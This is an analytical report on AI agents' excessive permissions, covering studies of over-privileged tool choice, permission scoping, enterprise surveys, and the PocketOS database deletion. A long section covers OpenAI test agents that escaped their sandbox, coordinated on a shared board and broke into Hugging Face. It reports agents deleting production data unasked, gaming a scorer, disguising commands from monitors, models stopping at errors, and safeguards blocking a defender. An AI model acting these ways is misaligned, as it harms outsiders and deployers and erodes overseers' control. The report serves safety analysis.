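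An agent with such a role could read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent in the account. It could also start other agents, run code through tools with higher privileges than its own, and download the software packages of unrelated programs. To access another agent's conversations, it needed a hard-to-guess identifier, but Unit 42 found one in a package that the same role allowed the agent to download. One successful prompt injection against a minor agent could therefore have compromised every agent in the account.

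Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation, advising customers to write their own narrower role. Palo Alto Networks sells software that looks for excessive permissions, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but AWS agreed with this one. Unit 42 does not report any real attack that used these roles.

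A warning helps only customers who read it, and those who rely on a one-command set-up are probably the least likely to go back and write a role by hand. A narrower default looks feasible, since the toolkit creates the agent's memory and package store itself and could limit the role to those. This would be less convenient, because a developer who later connects a second agent would get an error. But as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people quickly notice mistakes that deny access.

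### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whichever cloud they run on. Ibrahim and Li write that MCP requires OAuth 2.1, which protects the exchange of tokens better than earlier versions did, but the June 2025 version of MCP made authorisation optional. A web-based server that used authorisation was expected to follow the OAuth rules and had to reject tokens meant for another service. It was also not allowed to pass the agent's token on to a third party, which closed one route to the confused deputy problem. A server running on the user's own machine was supposed to get its credentials from its environment instead, for example from a key in the computer's settings.

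The protocol also sets few rules on how much access to grant. Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse, and Ibrahim and Li note that the newer OAuth leaves the rules on scopes and delegation unchanged. A tool supplier could offer a single scope covering every file a user owns and still comply. MCP therefore helps establish who is calling, but the supplier and the deployer determine whether the caller has more access than it needs.

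Suppliers can attach hints about what a tool does, for instance that it only reads data. Researchers have recently begun to test whether agents would make good use of such hints.

### Agents that choose too powerful a tool

In each of the 544 scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the study mentioned earlier, an agent receives an everyday task and six tools, each of which could complete it. Three are ordinary and three have more power than the task needs. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. The ordinary tools fail at first with a temporary error. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

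Six of the 11 models exceeded 30%. The rates ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Such training cut one small Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Tool errors explain most of these choices. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool straight away five times, but did so 35 times after two ordinary tools had failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, while its rate of over-privileged choices was 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. The 30% figure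 therefore mainly measures how agents react when tools fail, rather than how they behave when everything works.

Parkinson and colleagues then labelled each tool with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels cut over-privileged choices by Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the agent still turned to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once, so the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%.

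Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors worked much better. With both, the share fell to 39.3%, and the model completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. It still often used powerful tools unnecessarily. Even with the best combination, five of the eight models safely completed less than a third of scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all eight and may do better.

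Labels and instructions take almost no effort to add, but an agent can ignore them, and a malicious supplier can label a tool falsely. Removing the powerful tools is more reliable. In these scenarios, an agent could still have completed every task by retrying the ordinary tools, which all worked on the second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used the powerful tools, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped.

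### Permissions worked out for each task

Companies usually grant access by role, because nobody has time to work out which permissions each employee needs for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program could read it and work out the necessary permissions in a fraction of a second. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this with 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company.

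Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict from a task's description which permissions the task needed, and tested it on the other 100. The system granted a permission only if the agent's department was allowed to have it and the model predicted that the task needed it. Noyan measured how much access this removed by giving each permission a weight of one, two or three, with three for the riskiest.

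Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access that agents would have if each were granted all 15 permissions. Adding the task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. That baseline is unrealistically loose. For a company that already has department limits, the better comparison is with the access those limits leave in place, and the predictions removed 78% of that. Only about a tenth of the access that remained after both steps was unnecessary.

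However, the system withheld at least one permission that the task needed in 23 of the 100 tasks. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting of the system met both targets.

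When Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, replaced the small model at the same thresholds, it withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks instead of 21%, but granted an unnecessary one in 42% instead of 23%. Noyan argues that finer permissions would help more than a better model. The single permission "read the database" covers both a price list and the customer records, and it accounted for a third of the remaining weighted excess.

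The system also had rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. These rules had no effect while the predictions were working. When Noyan switched the predictions off, the rules cut the access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair. They failed because the department was allowed both, and the rule removed the one they needed before the work began. Refusing one permission only after an agent had used the other should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan did not test this.

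The experiment included no attacks, although an attacker who can influence a task's description can also influence which permissions the model predicts. The company and its tasks were invented. The system also fixed the permissions before the work started, which is hard to do when the agent has to discover what is wrong, as with the shop's faulty invoices.

These figures support the objection that narrow grants get in the way of legitimate work, at least for this system. But an agent that lacks a permission can ask for it instead of abandoning the task. A person would then get a question in about a quarter of tasks, far less often than if they were prompted before almost every action, and the question would concern something the system had not expected. Some deployers will still find that too much, and on most platforms they can return to a broad role at any time.

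## Companies: survey evidence and the PocketOS database deletion

Most large companies seem to give their agents broad access while believing that they have not. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. It did the survey for Cequence Security, which sells software for protecting and controlling agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 32.7% applied least privilege. At least 61% were therefore confident without following the rule that would justify their confidence. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the companies that did not apply least privilege relied on broad standing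 permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

### What companies report

In the EMA survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed reports that this total comprises 29% who saw a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. Impact could mean data exposure, disrupted operations, financial consequences or damage to reputation, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Seven organisations (3.5%) said they most often learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner. This may reflect harm outside the organisation but does not measure it, because a partner may notice a harmless mistake and a harmed customer may never find out the cause.

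Many of these companies would also be slow to stop an agent. Only 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. About 47% had no reliable list of their agents.

Illumio, another security company, sponsored a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. Zorz (2026) gives more of the wording in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Of those surveyed, 70% said that AI could now decide or act on its own in cases that had required a person's approval a year earlier. A company that lets an agent close routine support tickets could truthfully agree, so the figure does not mean that 70% let agents act without limits. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation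 or change a live system unchecked. In another survey that month, described by Pogorelec (2026) in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, 77% of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval, which is compatible with the 70% figure because the same company could give both answers.

Answers about oversight depend just as much on the question. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Rubrik, a data security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and just 23% said they had "full visibility" into the agents in their environments, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*.

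Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer, although most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has proved useful. He said companies therefore plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". This fits the finding that 62% had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

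### What the surveys can and cannot measure

All four named sponsors sell security products, so they benefit from alarming results. They also choose the questions and which answers to headline. The share of companies with an AI problem was 65% in EMA's survey and 76% in Illumio's, which also counted "warning signs". It was 95% in a survey of 600 security chiefs for Trellix, which asked about "insider risk" from agents, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. These figures do not show that the problem is growing or that one group of companies is less careful than another.

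The 65% would be hard to interpret even if the sponsor were neutral, because it is a share of companies rather than agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of acting out of scope in a year, independently of the others. A company with 10 agents then has about a 10% chance of at least one incident that year, and a company with 100 agents has a 63% chance. A high percentage may therefore mean that companies run many fairly reliable agents.

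The admissions are more credible than the confident answers. A security chief has little reason to understate the company's use of least privilege, so the true share may well be below 32.7%. But these answers do not show whether a few careless companies cause most of the harm, which is the key question for the weakest-deployer problem.

### Unused agents that keep their access

Arrakis Security, also a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks, which provides better evidence than asking executives what they believe. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that about 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. The 180-day figure is the safer measure of neglect because some agents run only once a quarter.

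The idle agents kept their credentials and connections. About a quarter of them could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. If that is right, nearly a fifth of all enabled agents were idle and could be started by a stranger. Across all the agents, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings.

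Arrakis's customers may not be typical, and a single company with hundreds of abandoned agents could greatly change the percentages. Still, abandoned agents are an unusually easy case for better precautions, because removing their access has almost no downside, while narrowing a working agent's access may interrupt useful work. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says abandoned agents keep their access because in most companies nobody owns the agent. EMA similarly found that companies had paused or discontinued about 30% of their pilot projects, often leaving live credentials behind. Automatic expiry, such as Microsoft's default policy for inactive agents, doesn't depend on an owner remembering to remove access.

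### What makers tell buyers

A company that wants to limit an agent's access needs to know which limits the product already has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information, including guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing, on each of 30 prominent agents. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

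Products for automating business tasks had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. Makers documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. For 7 of the 13 business products, they described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing. HubSpot, for example, requires approval by default when a customer builds an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot also named a firm that had tested its security, but published neither the method nor the results.

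The researchers did not test the products, so a missing entry may mean only that the maker has not publicly described a control. A large bank can ask for details before it signs a contract, but a small business usually has to rely on what is published. The index covers products as of the end of 2025, and some makers will have disclosed more since.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the system where mistakes should not affect customers. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

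Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

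The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. The agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Even the third of companies in EMA's survey that can contain an agent within minutes would have been too late to stop it.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without being asked. Crane presents this as a confession, but The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, argues that a language model cannot report its own reasons and only generates plausible text from the conversation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes the same point. The agent's statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test environment is therefore weak evidence of the cause. But if the rules were in its instructions, as Crane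 says, they did not prevent the deletion.

### What Railway recovered, and what remains in dispute

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane had been in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for all its customers.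 Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Crane's post had drawn millions of readers by the time he announced the recovery, and it is unclear whether a less visible customer would have received the same help.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that the company offered narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment, but acknowledged that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. The Daily WTF tried the narrowest token and found that it could do anything within its environment. A token for managing the production site's domains could therefore still have deleted the production database. A narrower token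 would have helped only if PocketOS had limited it to a different environment.

Cursor's part is less clear, because Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The Daily WTF notes that, according to the same documentation, third-party tools connected through MCP need approval for each action unless the user puts them on an allowlist. It infers that PocketOS had turned this protection off. But the agent sent its request from the terminal, not through MCP, and Crane does not say in the post whether terminal commands needed approval. PocketOS may have switched off a check, or Cursor's may have failed.

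### Which single change would have prevented the loss?

Each party either granted something that made the deletion possible or left out a precaution that could have limited the damage.

| Party | Grant or omission | Change that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway | Keep the token out of the agent's reach |
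| Cursor | Gave the agent a terminal that could send the request, with written rules that did not stop it | Block such requests, or make a person approve them |
| Anthropic | Supplied a model that took a destructive step nobody had requested | Train the model to stop and ask |
| Railway | Accepted a domain token for deletion, and deleted volumes immediately when the request came through the API | Limit tokens by operation, and delay deletion |

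Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent had no access to another usable credential. But this safeguard depends on every customer knowing what each of its tokens can do, and PocketOS did not know. Further training would have made the deletion less likely but still possible. An approval prompt would have worked only if somebody had read it closely, and the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers that did not show it was in production.

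Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The Daily WTF was sceptical, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as proof that the customer intended the action. This assumption is less reasonable for agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* warns that a credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything it might do there. But a confirmation would interrupt the scripts that many companies use to delete things automatically. Prisma, which makes database tools, tries to avoid this by requiring a person's consent for its most destructive commands only when it detects an agent. A company can't rely on such detection if the agent can bypass the tool and send its own request, as the PocketOS agent did.

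Delaying the deletion was the best single remedy. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. With the same delay in the API, PocketOS would probably still have gone offline, but it could have restored the database as soon as it noticed. A delay also lets automated scripts run as before and protects customers who never think about their tokens. Railway added the delay to the API within days.

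Railway could have acted sooner. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Cooper told ABC News that Railway had already been developing the planned improvements to its platform before the PocketOS deletion.

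The delay does not, however, stop an agent with the right access from overwriting records inside a database, because that leaves the volume in place. Tokens limited by operation would have prevented both the deletion and the outage. Abdelwahab promised the smaller change of making each token's level of access clearer. Railway also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but this does not help if the agent can also read an older token with full access.

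### Harm to PocketOS and to its customers

PocketOS lost its production database for about two days. Its founder spent a day on emergency repairs and expected to need weeks to reconcile the payment records of new customers, whose accounts were missing from the restored backup. PocketOS, the deployer, had chosen the agent and stored the token, and these losses fell on it, which gave it a strong reason to be more careful.

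The rental businesses had made neither choice. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect vehicles, and according to Crane the businesses had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations were missing, and every affected business had to do urgent manual work. Railway recovered the bookings on Sunday. Crane doesn't say how many businesses were affected or how much money they lost in total.

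This is clear evidence of spillover harm, but not of a true weakest link. The deletion harmed people who depended on PocketOS, but not rental firms that used other software or Railway's other customers. Unlike strangers, the affected rental businesses could complain to PocketOS or leave, so the deployer bears some of the harm. Their own precautions also helped, because they could rebuild some of the missing records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails kept outside PocketOS.

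In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another Railway customer reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post. Crane, who said "I thought we were protected," told ABC News that the incident had not reduced PocketOS's use of AI.

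## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a test environment that harmed an outsider

PocketOS relied on a model and tools made by other companies. The least careful deployer may instead be a leading AI laboratory, which can run models that nobody else has, with settings that no customer can choose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

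### What OpenAI meant the agents to reach

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI (2026) explained that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the classifiers that stop customers from using them for high-risk hacking and used versions that refused fewer requests. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards. The other, a research model trained for persistence and teamwork, did most of the damage. Only a few OpenAI employees used it.

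Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents often need extra software, so they could install packages that a service on OpenAI's internal network fetched from outside. The table compares this plan with what happened, based mostly on OpenAI's technical report.

| | What OpenAI intended | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet** | Package installation only | The public internet |
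| **Other agents** | No contact between separate test runs | A message board with about 1,200 participants |
| **Package service** | Permission to install software | Administrator control |
| **OpenAI's research network** | Nothing outside the sandbox | Administrator control of a cluster of machines, and stored passwords and keys |
| **Other organisations** | Nothing | Parts of Hugging Face's live systems, and accounts on four other services |

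The plan followed the usual advice, with the network off and one narrow exception. But the package service could reach the internet, and the agents found ways to make it send requests for them. This made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. All the agents also shared the service, so agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate could leave messages there for one another.

### Warning signs from May to July

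The agents had been doing this for weeks, and not only in hacking tests. On 12 May an agent in an ordinary training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service. That day, agents in another research project used access tokens they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the message board activity and forbidden internet access.

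On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the credential many agents had shared, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

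OpenAI had closed one way out but had not stopped the agents from looking for others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how important the message board was, although other employees had seen it in May and June.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, almost eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI then stopped the tests. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 21 July it disclosed its role. The technical report followed on 26 August.

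### The damage, and what limited it

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some internal data. They went from one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it bears those costs unless somebody compensates it.

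The agents also downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account and took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login.

One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that careless users had exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them on the message board for the others. Many agents were searching and sharing what they found, so one exposed credential was enough to give them all a start. The defenders therefore faced something close to a weakest-link problem. Narrow credentials still limited the agents' access in some cases. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained the temporary credentials of one Hugging Face machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. Other agents got further with more powerful credentials.

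Hugging Face's defences detected the attack before OpenAI did, but they did not keep it out. This counts against the view that an uncontrolled agent will usually fail against a well-protected target, though one case cannot show how often such agents succeed.

### Commercial models refused to help the defender

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This reduced days of work to hours and kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

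Strict settings thus slowed a defender in an emergency, while the attacking agents ran with most of those settings removed. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself, but a smaller victim might not. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but does not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Such exceptions avoid much of the delay caused by strict defaults, if defenders can get approval before they need it.

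### What outside assessors found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% took part.

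Most of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the hacking. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they got each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

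Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. The agent Ash had made the same mistake when it accepted a stranger's confirmation in place of its owner's. A few agents refused to take part, but their refusal did not protect Hugging Face from the others.

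Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, uses the incident to ask how changes to the environment could prevent an attack even if nobody can predict what the agents want. In the model, no agent attacks unless the agents' confidence that the scorer checks their methods exceeds

η / (η + s)

where η is the danger they see in attacking, and s is how far the attackers, alone and together, can alter the record of what they did. If η and s are equal, the threshold is 50%. If better protection of the records cuts s to a quarter of its value, the threshold rises to 80%, and if nobody can alter them, attacking is never worthwhile. The model describes the hundreds of agents who joined in, but not the few whose discoveries made the attack possible.

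It is unclear how well OpenAI's records were protected. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if Wijk and colleagues were reading different logs, but the difference matters because much of OpenAI's new monitoring depends on accurate records.

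The assessors took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removal. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so their report does not confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

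### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines, which isolate it more firmly from the host computer. Two independent barriers must also separate that code from the network. OpenAI is restricting research systems to a short list of approved outside addresses. It bars the riskiest work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled store of saved pages in specific cases. It also removed the package service from the environment where the tests had run.

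A monitoring system now reads the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that involves tools. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. The new rule is a fail-safe default, although it still relies on people following it.

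OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

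The incident also set back OpenAI, which paused some training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The public harm to another company led to a much broader response than the July outage, which had led to narrow repairs and a restart within two days.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

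The public learned of the breach only in September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) describes officials' anger that OpenAI took months to disclose it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays in Canberra. Late notice can increase the harm, because a victim who doesn't know about a break-in cannot replace stolen credentials or close the security gap.

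The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). An agent can therefore break into an outsider's system even when no one has asked it to hack anything.

### An exceptional test or ordinary practice?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It also had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because classifiers that block hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. The automated reviewer in Codex would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

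If those results hold, customers' agents are much safer than the ones in the test. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to find the exposed credentials. Seven agents might have achieved much less, though, because there would have been fewer to help one another.

However, some of the risks were not necessary for the test. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would not have stopped them from showing what they could do, and OpenAI already did this for many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not for these tests. The test also did not require a shared credential, or a restart two days after OpenAI had found that the package service was compromised.

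OpenAI also acknowledges that research work "often" lacks the safeguards it gives customers. The May incidents, which happened in training on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet, support the view that missing safeguards were ordinary practice. Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents escaped from tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is too many to be an isolated failure, but the count combines serious and minor failures and doesn't measure how often they happen.

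Internal use is sometimes more restricted than customer use. For example, OpenAI's customers can give Codex full access, but its employees cannot. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that OpenAI's training and testing routinely had fewer safeguards than its products, while its everyday coding work did not.

Even in the test, OpenAI was not the deployer that gave its agents the most access. An OpenClaw user in full mode often gives an agent an open internet connection and a personal computer, while OpenAI's agents officially had neither. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, some for days, using models that were unusually capable and less likely to refuse. A small gap in its precautions could therefore lead to more damage than a much larger gap in a hobbyist's. The deployer with the loosest permissions may not be the one who poses the greatest risk.

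### The European Commission's response

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission, which can fine AI developers under the EU's AI Act, had asked both companies in October for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

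Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and in October legal experts doubted that it covered incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat these incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover the work in which OpenAI used the fewest safeguards.

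## Insurance: pricing careless deployment

The European Commission can fine an AI developer after an incident, but an insurer can charge a deployer more for loose permissions before anything goes wrong. The insurer has a reason to do so because it pays if an insured agent causes a loss. Whether higher premiums would make careless deployers more careful depends on how much they could save by improving and whether they buy insurance.

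### How an insurer could raise precautions

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists insurers' main tools. An insurer can require a company to meet a safety standard before selling it cover, charge safer companies less, inspect them during the policy, and refuse claims from those that broke its terms. It can also turn away the worst applicants. If the online shop applied, an insurer might insist that the agent never hold an administrator's key, offer a discount if a person must approve deletions, and check the settings every few months. Refusing claims does less for outsiders, because if the shop broke a condition and the insurer refuses to pay, the customers whose data the agent leaked may get nothing.

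Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout acknowledges this risk but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where people already had too little reason to be careful. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers most of the street benefits from every fireproofed house. Similarly, a company insuring both of Kunreuther and Heal's airlines would count the losses that each airline ignores because they fall on the other.

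### When a discount is large enough

Suppose an agent with broad access has a 5% chance each year of causing an incident that costs its deployer $200,000, mostly in compensation to customers. Narrower credentials and a required approval for deletions would cut the chance to 1% and cost $3,000 a year in staff time. The expected loss is $10,000 a year without these controls and $2,000 with them. An insurer that keeps a fifth of each premium for expenses and profit would charge $12,500 and $2,500, so the deployer could save $10,000 a year in premiums by spending $3,000 on the controls.

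A deployer who underestimates the risk may still adopt the controls because of the premium. If the deployer believes the risk is only 1% and the controls would cut it to 0.2%, they would seem worth $1,600 a year, less than they cost. A quote from an insurer with better information would change that calculation.

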